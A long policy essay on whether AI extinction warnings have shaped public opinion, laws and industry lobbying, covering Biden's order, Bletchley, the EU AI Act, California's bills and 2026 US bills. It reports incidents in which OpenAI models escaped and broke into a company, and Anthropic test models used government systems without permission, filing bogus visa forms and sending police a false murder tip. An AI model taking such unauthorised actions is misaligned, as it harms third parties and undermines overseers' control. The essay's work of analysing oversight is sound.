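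Extinction has probably moved up in the ranking of public concerns, though whether it still comes last depends on what people are ranking. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to prioritise keeping AI under human control. But human control is a broader and less alarming idea than extinction, and respondents could call both priorities very important.

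Quinnipiac asked people to choose which of two dangers worried them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI doing so. This doesn't show that people worry more about present harms than about extinction, because someone who uses AI to design a pathogen could also threaten human survival.

None of this shows which message would now get people to act. At the end of October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of American voters still opposed companies building superintelligence, but opposing something in a poll takes no effort. The ranking that Trippenbach and colleagues found in 2025 may have changed, and repeating their test with the same 18 messages would show whether it has.

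### What would settle the matter

The most useful experiment would last months instead of minutes. Researchers could give several thousand people a weekly selection of AI news. One group would get the usual mix, a second would get extinction stories in addition to it, and a third would get extinction stories in place of stories about present harms. Comparing the first two groups would show whether extinction stories change how people think about present harms. The third group would show what happens when editors have to choose between the two kinds of story. At the end, participants could divide a real sum of money between charities, which would measure priorities better than ratings because giving more to one cause leaves less for the others. A follow-up a few months later would show whether any effect lasted.

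Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, could show how people's views changed in the autumn of 2026, a period no experiment can recreate. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans about AI, including its expected effect on jobs, in February and March and again in June and July. Surveying the same people again could show whether those who became more afraid of extinction also became less worried about work. Researchers would have to account for differences between people who follow AI news closely and those who don't.

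Researchers could also test the distraction hypothesis by comparing liberals with conservatives. YouGov found that fear of extinction rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. If that fear distracts people from present harms, liberals' concern about bias, surveillance and lost jobs should have fallen relative to conservatives'. Party loyalties could distort the comparison, especially after President Trump called the danger a hoax. But if liberals' concern about those harms also rose, it would be hard to argue that fear of extinction had displaced it.

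## Whether the warning has steered law and government toward future systems

Governments pass only a few technology laws a year, so fear of extinction could push present harms off the agenda even if voters kept worrying about both. Kayser-Bril thinks this happened in Europe in 2023. MIRI thinks governments have done far too little about the AI systems it fears. The best way to check these claims is to look at what the laws require, whom they apply to, and what happens to anyone who refuses to comply.

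"Future systems" can mean either frontier models or superintelligence here. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and companies already train and use them. Superintelligence is still hypothetical. Lawmakers may regulate frontier models because they fear extinction, or in response to something a model did recently.

### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five months after the one-sentence extinction statement. The order doesn't contain the word "extinction", and much of it concerned AI already in use. Biden told federal agencies to tackle algorithmic discrimination in housing, hiring, public benefits and criminal justice, and other sections dealt with workers, patients, students and privacy.

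The frontier rules were in the order's section on safety and security. A company training a large enough model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, a hundred times the cap that Andrea Miotti wanted. No model known at the time had reached it, so in that sense the rule was about future systems. The order's examples of dangerous abilities included help with weapons and powerful cyberattacks. They also included evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", which expresses the fear of a rogue machine in legal language.

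These reporting duties were almost the only new ones that Biden placed directly on private companies. He used a 1950 law that lets presidents give orders to industry for national defence. The duties were weak, because a company could report that its model had failed every test and still release it. To address present harms, Biden mostly told agencies to write guidance, for instance for landlords who use software to screen tenants.

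The difference seems to support the critics, but older laws explain part of it. Congress banned discrimination in hiring in 1964, and the ban also covers employers who discriminate with software. No comparable law covered a model that deceives its makers, so Biden had a bigger legal gap to fill there.

The toughest duties under Biden's order applied to the government itself. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to test and monitor any AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to stop using it if they hadn't complied by December. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, which ended the reporting on frontier systems. His budget office kept a version of the rules for agencies, so in this case a duty about present harms lasted longer than the one about future systems.

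### Who was at Bletchley Park

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit is the best example for people who say the warning captured governments, because three of its four opening discussions were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth covered elections, bias, crime and global inequality together.

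The guest list was broader than that agenda suggests. It included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Tencent, along with the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. It also included some prominent critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, was not on the list.

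The federation helped organise an open letter to Sunak, signed by more than 100 organisations and individuals. The signatories called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said it had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. Their examples were a worker fired by an algorithm and a borrower profiled by a lender based on postcode. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made a similar point in a speech in London during the summit. She asked whether it wasn't "existential" for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

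The objection to the agenda was fair, but it is harder to show that the summit deprived those workers of any legal protection. The 28 countries and the European Union that signed the Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, and also mentioned bias and privacy, but they took on no binding duties about either. Sunak's government had already decided in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, to leave AI to existing regulators without giving them new legal powers, so the statement can't have caused that decision.

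### From Safety to Security

Sunak also used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said its work wouldn't change, but the government now described its focus as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was deeply concerned that the government had dropped bias from the institute's remit.

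Birtwistle's complaint is a good one, but the change that came with the new name was towards dangers that have a culprit, not simply from present harms to future ones. The institute also gained a team to work with the Home Office on crimes that people already commit with AI, such as fraud and making child abuse images. A biased benefits system, for which the government itself may be responsible, is harder to fit into the work of a security ministry than a hostile state or a fraudster.

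The institute's name is a poor guide to its research as well. In its July 2026 test, a model attacked a real software project, which is about as close to the rogue-machine story as an experiment can safely get. The United States also dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### What binds most strongly in Europe

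Of the three, only the EU's AI Act of 2024 is a full statute with heavy fines. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 to deal with particular uses of AI, and negotiators added most of the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The heaviest penalties, up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, are for banned practices such as social scoring and reading emotions at work, all of which are present harms or close to it.

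The tier below the bans covers *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps the police. Their makers must check the data, keep records and let a person oversee the system. The Act separately requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, fall into this group unless the developer can show otherwise. The Act's introduction lists loss of control among the risks, but also discrimination and disinformation. Breaking either set of duties can bring a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

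| Text | Present harms | Frontier models | Strongest duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Agencies must test AI that affects rights or safety; others mostly get guidance | Companies must report training and test results | For companies, frontier reporting; for agencies, the duty to test or stop |
| Bletchley Declaration | A mention of bias and privacy | A promise to study the risks together | None |
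| EU AI Act | Bans on some uses, controls on high-risk ones | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | The bans |

On paper, then, European lawmakers treated present harms more severely than future ones, but they put the frontier duties into effect first. Those duties began to apply in August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Rejected job applicants in Europe therefore have to wait another year for protections that were due by now.

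Fear of extinction probably didn't cause the delay. The Commission's stated reasons were that technical standards weren't ready and that companies needed simpler rules. These reasons are closer to Marc Andreessen's arguments than to MIRI's. If lawmakers had wanted to move effort from biased software to superintelligence, they would presumably have made the frontier rules stricter at the same time.

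The same amendment did make one rule about present harms stricter by banning "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Hardly anyone defends nudification apps, whereas thousands of employers and banks use software that the high-risk rules would cover. Legislators do still act on some present harms, at least when the victims are easy to picture and few businesses object.

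### Congress in 2023

American senators heard the warning at length in 2023. In May, Sam Altman told a subcommittee led by Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley that AI could "go quite wrong", and suggested a federal agency to license the most powerful models. Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio testified in July. In the autumn Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed "insight forums" with company chiefs, researchers, union leaders and campaigners.

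Extinction does not seem to have dominated the Senate's attention, since only one of its nine AI forums was about "doomsday scenarios". Others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The senators who ran the forums published a policy roadmap in 2024 that called for at least $32 billion a year in research spending, but it led to no statute on either present or future dangers.

When Congress did pass a notable AI law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, it addressed a present harm. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* quotes a June 2026 statement in which Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that there was still no federal law governing how companies build, test or release the most powerful systems.

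Some states moved faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California and New York did so in 2025, before any model had broken into a real company and before Jacob Coxon was publicly known. States can therefore pass such laws without a scandal, although Congress seems to need more of a push.

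### The turn before Coxon

The White House also began to change course before Coxon resigned. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Officials must develop classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered" (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

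The scheme is voluntary, so companies may refuse to take part. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) notes that Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, criticised the order for what it still let companies do. Even so, Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called the order a notable departure for an administration that had resisted regulation.

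The most likely reason is what the newest models could do. Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and big technology companies (Fortune, 2026). Arnold & Porter describe the order as an attempt to act before hackers and criminals get tools like these. A president can have that concern without believing that AI will kill everyone. The decision was also close, since Trump had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

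Congress moved in July. Two bipartisan bills came out on the 23rd, more than six weeks before Coxon's post:

- **The AI Kill Switch Act:** Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).
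- **The FRONTIER Act:** Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with more duties for bigger developers. Trahan was among the first co-sponsors whom Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists.

Baeza Garcia (2026) points out in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the kill-switch bill followed the attack by OpenAI's escaped models. The FRONTIER Act is long and technical enough that its sponsors had probably been working on it for months, so the attack may explain when it was introduced better than what it contains.

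### From a resignation to the SI Force

Coxon posted his resignation on 8 September. Evan Hubinger agreed with him the next day and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc reports. Politicians can't check his 10% estimate of the risk, but they can ask a company for its plan, so the admission was more useful to them.

Bernie Sanders quickly used such admissions, writing on 9 September that even AI's own builders accept it could endanger humanity's future, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that by 10 September senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill that they might introduce within a week.

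The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) gives Coxon's resignation too much credit for uniting three senators with very different views of AI behind one bill, which it says a decade of hearings and vetoed bills had failed to do. Hawley and Blumenthal, who also disagree about most things, had introduced a bill to test advanced AI a year earlier.

Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on it. In the letter, which Solender obtained, they argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had broken into public websites and "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to computer networks. In the passages he quotes, they rely on what the models had done and on the weakness of the industry's tests, and don't mention extinction.

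Some advocates cited both recent incidents and existential risk. On 16 September a coalition wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts together warranted a strong response. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), describes the risks as catastrophic and "plausibly existential". The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's campaign arm, but also Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, three groups that mostly work on products people already use.

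That coalition is mixed evidence on whether the warning distracts from present harms, because it can be read as both cooperation and a ranking of priorities. Consumer groups didn't have to abandon their usual causes to sign, and they complained about products that endanger users. But they put binding standards for advanced AI in the "minimum threshold" and listed child safety rules for chatbots among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

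None of this led to a quick vote. Republican senator John Kennedy planned to ask on the 16th for unanimous consent to his own kill-switch bill, which would have companies, not the government, control the switch. A single objection can block such a request. He told Everett and Gold (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that passing a broader AI bill before the elections "would be impossible".

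A week later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, in the clearest case of legislators writing law for AI that doesn't exist. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that their proposal would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, and would pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

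Even this bill partly concerns the present. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons. The ban could cover some current models, depending on how officials defined these characteristics. Sanders compared the danger to Chernobyl and to a pandemic, and also worried about democracy and the financial system.

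### Trump's new vocabulary

On 29 September, two weeks after calling AI extinction a hoax, Trump signed an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order applies to official communications but not to statutes. A week before signing it, he had said at the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake".

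American officials now use almost the same word for today's chatbots that MIRI uses for a machine that might kill everyone. This usage makes existing products sound grander but doesn't indicate how dangerous they are. It may also make a ban on superintelligence harder to discuss, since a voter could reasonably think Sanders wants to ban ChatGPT.

The same day, six companies signed the accord on voluntary standards. The vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord's four parts centre on independent audits and strong internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

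On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) lists its leaders as Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also joined. The choice of an intelligence chief as chairman suggests that Trump sees AI mainly as a matter of national security, rather than of problems such as biased hiring.

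Five days later the SI Force stopped describing cooperation as voluntary. Anthropic had told the government that its models had used official and other systems without permission. One test model had sent the State Department 20 visa applications through a public web form, and another had given Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the SI Force responded by telling all AI companies to disclose incidents at once and repair any harm, and called this "not optional".

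The incidents were tiny compared with extinction. The State Department processed none of the applications, and nobody had hacked its systems. Yet the incidents prompted a firmer demand from the White House than any open letter had. It is unclear how firm the demand is, because the SI Force named no penalty for a company that stays silent.

In December the six companies agreed to deadlines for their pledges. By December 31 each must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By the end of January they must have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and nobody has said when the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

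### The bills on the table in December

After the elections, which gave Democrats control of Congress from January, the proposals became much more detailed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for testing advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. As of 4 December, Congress hadn't passed any of the bills below.

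| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Require a way to slow or shut down powerful systems | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Unveiled on 23 September, then without a bill number |
| FRONTIER | Trahan (Democrat) | Require independent testing, without binding federal safety standards | Introduced in July as H.R. 9925; since revised, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor |
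| MONITOR | Schiff (Democrat) | Require a licence before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Put government testers inside companies and set binding standards | Discussion draft |

SAFE, the strongest bill, is also the least advanced. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the text is still a draft for comment. The bill has one Republican sponsor, while MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER have none. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once.

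SAFE would let CAISI require meaningful human oversight of AI research and limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to effectively forbid fully automated AI research. This is the warning's most obvious influence on a bill. The law, which a Republican from Utah is helping to write, could stop an intelligence explosion of the kind I. J. Good speculated about in 1965.

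SAFE also addresses kinds of incidents that have already happened. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, such as breaking into a company's systems. A chatbot user or the victim of a false police tip might also benefit, depending on how courts interpret "unintended".

None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. That is a big change from July, when the FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork. This matters to politicians who care about present harms, because states have written many of the rules on deepfakes and automated decisions. A federal frontier law that overrode those rules would have been a case of concern about future dangers displacing action on present ones.

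The bills focus heavily on frontier models, and none would do much for someone whose application for a flat is rejected by an algorithm. But Biden's 2023 reporting threshold was above every known model, while the 2026 bills cover systems that had already broken into companies and filled in government forms. It would therefore be misleading to say that Congress has turned from real systems to hypothetical ones, except perhaps in Sanders and Casar's ban.

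### What moved the politicians

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that new laws become possible when a recognised problem, a ready-made solution and a favourable political mood coincide. His theory allows the rival explanations to be partly right about different things.

The warning alone explains least about when lawmakers act. Senator Adam Schiff wrote in September 2026 that he had been "hearing about the existential threat to humankind for years" (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). If he heard the same message in 2023 and 2026 but introduced MONITOR only after hearing it in 2026, something else must have changed. He mentioned rogue agents and progress faster than experts had expected, as well as appeals from experts and executives.

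But the warning does explain why politicians had solutions available. In 2023, Altman, Miotti and the Future of Life Institute proposed licences, kill switches and pauses. Without that work, a senator alarmed by a hacking incident might have proposed a stricter computer-crime law instead. The warning probably also affected how people understood the incidents, so that someone who had heard of misalignment would see a program sending off 20 bogus visa forms as a sign of worse to come rather than a nuisance.

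The insider explanation accounts well for the attention Coxon's post received. Within a week of the post, Sanders had announced his bill and older proposals were being considered again. Lieu was again promoting his kill switch proposal and privately suggested that Democrats create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House. However, Geoffrey Hinton and Jan Leike were also insiders, and Congress did nothing comparable after their warnings. Outsiders may take an insider's warning much more seriously once they have seen something that fits it.

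The documentary evidence is strongest for the influence of incidents, because politicians cited them when they acted. The kill-switch bill followed one hack, Hawley and Blumenthal based their letter on several, and the SI Force named the disclosures that prompted its reporting demand. But politicians' stated reasons may not be their real ones. A Republican senator moved by Coxon might still prefer to talk about hacking, which sounds less like science fiction and doesn't contradict the president's view that extinction is a hoax.

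Visible advances best explain the June order, because it came before both the summer's incidents and the resignation. Advances also made the incidents possible, since a weaker model couldn't have escaped, so it is hard to separate the two as explanations. Without Mythos, there might have been no order in June and no hack in July.

The election explains more about what Congress didn't do. Speaker Johnson sent the House home without a vote, and Kennedy thought a broad bill was impossible before the elections and probably in the lame-duck session too. Public opinion alone can't account for the change in September, since a 2025 Gallup poll had already found that 80% of American adults put rules for AI safety and data security ahead of faster innovation, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. But November's result changed who will control the committees, and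 the toughest bills with full text appeared within weeks of it.

The most plausible account combines these explanations. Advances in hacking ability prompted the White House to act in June, incidents gave Congress a problem it could describe without mentioning extinction, and Coxon made far more people pay attention. Those who gave the warning had proposed many of the remedies years before. Solender notes that recent bipartisan laws in Washington have tended to follow crises such as the pandemic. If that pattern holds, another serious incident would help SAFE more than another resignation would.

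### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Congress publishes the date on which each member co-sponsors a bill, so researchers could test what drew support to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the kill-switch bill and the original FRONTIER Act, which all existed before Coxon's post. If most co-sponsors joined between 23 July and 7 September, that would suggest incidents had more influence. A jump in the following fortnight would point to Coxon's post, and a jump after 3 November would point to the election. Researchers would have to compare each period with the usual pace for that time of year, because Congress is in recess for most of August.

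Successive drafts of the bills would be better evidence of what influenced them than dates alone. A clause that first appeared in late July is unlikely to have been influenced by a resignation in September. Legislators' offices keep earlier versions and their requests to the lawyers who write bills, and some staff would probably explain the changes once the bills had passed or failed. SAFE is the most interesting case because its liability rule looks like a response to the hacks, and its limits on the pace of development look like a response to the race that Coxon described. In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Hashim (2026) judged weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Comparing the texts would show whether any of the company's wording survived.

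Legislators in London and Brussels could read Coxon's posts and reports of the escapes as easily as those in Washington, but they faced no American midterms. If they also moved towards binding rules for frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, the election becomes a weaker explanation.

An experiment could separate the effect of an insider's warning from the effect of a real incident. Researchers could send legislative staff one of four short briefings about the same danger, written by either a company employee or a professor and with or without a real hacking case, and then ask which bills they would recommend. Legislators' offices have taken part in similar studies, although a staff member's survey answer does not commit the legislator to a vote.

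The distraction claim needs a different test, because bills don't show what lawmakers dropped. Researchers could count the hearings, staff hours and votes that the same committees gave to hiring software, surveillance and deepfakes before and after September 2026. The new Congress will make this easier, because the Democrats who will run the committees have promised to act on both kinds of danger and will have to choose which to hear first.

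## Whose interests the warning has served

Critics often attack the warning by asking who gains from it. AI companies may gain investment or friendlier laws, campaigners may gain donations, and officials may gain power. But profiting from the warning doesn't make a company insincere, and a company that tries to profit from it may fail. Fundraising documents, lobbying papers and election spending can provide evidence of who gained and how, but not of whether AI threatens humanity.

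### Four charges that can be checked

The charge against the companies combines at least four claims, and different records bear on each.

| Claim: the warning... | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| raises investment | Pitches that use the danger as a selling point | Pitches about products and sales; money that follows new models |
| wins favourable rules | Lobbyists using the danger to get rules their company wanted | Companies fighting the rules that the warning inspired |
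| burdens smaller rivals | Costly duties that also apply to small firms, with big companies in favour | Exemptions for small firms, with big companies opposed |
| wards off rules on present harms | Lobbyists asking officials to regulate extinction instead of bias | Lobbyists relying on other arguments |

Investors' private reasons are hard to learn, but one pitch to them leaked. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch. A reader who believed this might also worry about extinction, but Anthropic was asking for money on the promise of the power and profit that such a lead would bring. If OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, their prospectuses will be better evidence of investors' reasons, because lawyers will have checked them closely.

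Companies have also tried to keep dangers quiet, which is hard to explain if fear brings in money. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reported on a letter from current and former staff. A month later, as Swoboda and colleagues recount, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that the company's contracts deterred employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. Perhaps executives like to discuss distant dangers in general terms but don't want staff to discuss particular ones. That would fit the critics' suspicions fairly well, though it is a narrower claim than that fear sells.

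Elon Musk is the easiest executive to suspect. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. A six-month pause would have held OpenAI back while he hired staff and bought chips. Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who signed kept to the pause, and compares the letter with Musk's 2013 publicity for the "hyperloop", a proposed transport system that he thinks Musk promoted to derail a Californian high-speed railway. California kept building the railway, slowly, so the comparison is better evidence that Musk habitually uses this tactic than that it works. Kayser-Bril also doubts that the executives met to agree on a strategy, and thinks it more likely that each saw how useful the story was.

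### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

When Sam Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models, many people took it as a bid to shut out competitors. OpenAI set out its position more fully six days later in *Governance of superintelligence*. The company wanted "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems, but no licences or audits for anything below superintelligence, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*. The founders warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

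The exemption would have spared start-ups and open-source projects, which counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted to burden them with paperwork. But it would also have spared every product OpenAI was then selling. OpenAI was asking for very little, since it wanted strict rules only for systems nobody had built and light ones for the products it sold.

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe followed the same line. In September 2022 the company sent officials a paper, which Time magazine later obtained, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act, though particular uses of it might be. In May 2023, eight days after asking senators to require licences, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might have to leave the European market if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he took that back within days.

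This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted weaker rules on current models than its public statements suggested, but poor evidence that the warning helped to get them. The 2022 paper predates the famous warnings, and any software company might make its argument that the tool is general, so regulation should apply to the people who use it for something risky. Kayser-Bril has a slightly better example in Ursula von der Leyen's speech of September 2023, in which she praised the American companies' voluntary rules seconds after repeating the extinction sentence. Even so, the final Act put binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

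The most serious attempt to remove those duties came instead from France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023, after lobbying by the French start-up Mistral, among others, they proposed to let model developers regulate themselves. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later likened belief in artificial general intelligence to belief in God. A company can evidently fight regulation without invoking the warning, and dismissing it may work just as well.

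### What California's two bills asked for

Two bills by California state senator Scott Wiener are the best test so far of whose interests the warning has served, because they turned it into legal duties and forced companies to take sides.

The 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. Few if any models then met those thresholds. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harms. Outside auditors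 would have checked compliance every year. If a violation caused harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which is mostly about disclosure. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and must not punish whistleblowers. The law does not require audits or a shutdown capability, and it does not ban the release of a dangerous model. The maximum penalty is $1 million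 per violation.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead | Asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European schemes |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| Google | Objected | Took no prominent position, though trade groups it belongs to opposed it |
| Meta | Opposed it, partly because of its openly released models | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step once Newsom had signed |
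| xAI | Musk backed it | Took no prominent position |

Most large AI companies tried to stop SB 1047, though the bill was their chance to use fear of catastrophe to crush small competitors, if that was what they wanted. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, protested that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and then opposed it when it arrived. That charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it is close to the opposite of the charge of capture, which faults companies for wanting the warning to become law.

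A more limited version of the capture theory is still defensible. Anthropic's amendments moved SB 1047 away from enforcing precautions in advance and towards penalties after a disaster or an imminent threat, which suited Anthropic because it wanted to design its own precautions. SB 53 then required large developers to publish the kind of safety plan that Anthropic already published. The law therefore asked little new of Anthropic, while binding rivals who might otherwise have stopped publishing their plans. Its maximum penalty equalled roughly 75 minutes of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $7 billion a year by October 2025.

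Newsom's reasons for the veto are awkward for critics of the warning. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he feared that the bill would burden California's AI companies, but he also objected that focusing on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive. Critics make a similar complaint about extinction talk, and here it helped the biggest companies escape a law they disliked. The narrower bills he signed, such as those on deepfakes, suggest that his objection was at least partly sincere.

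### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that people should be somewhat afraid of what AI was becoming. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

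Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded a week later with a statement listing the policies on which Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration. He wrote that the company would prefer one federal standard to many state laws. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because tens of thousands of them were its customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

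Amodei was closer to the truth than Sacks about start-ups, although "exempted" was an overstatement, since smaller developers of frontier models still have some duties under SB 53. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has none. Sacks was also wrong to hold Anthropic responsible for the states' AI bills. State legislators introduced around a thousand of them in 2025, many about deepfakes, chatbots and the government's own use of AI. Voters' dislike of fake nudes gave legislators a reason to act without Anthropic's prompting.

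The part about strategy is harder to judge. Anthropic sells itself to businesses as the careful company, so public fear of careless AI helps its brand. If every developer has to match Anthropic's precautions, Anthropic no longer loses money by taking them. But someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe would want the same law, so Anthropic's support for SB 53 can't settle the question. Its position on a law that hurt it more than its rivals would be better evidence. Anthropic's own draft bill, which Hashim judged weak, suggests that there are limits to the regulation the company wants.

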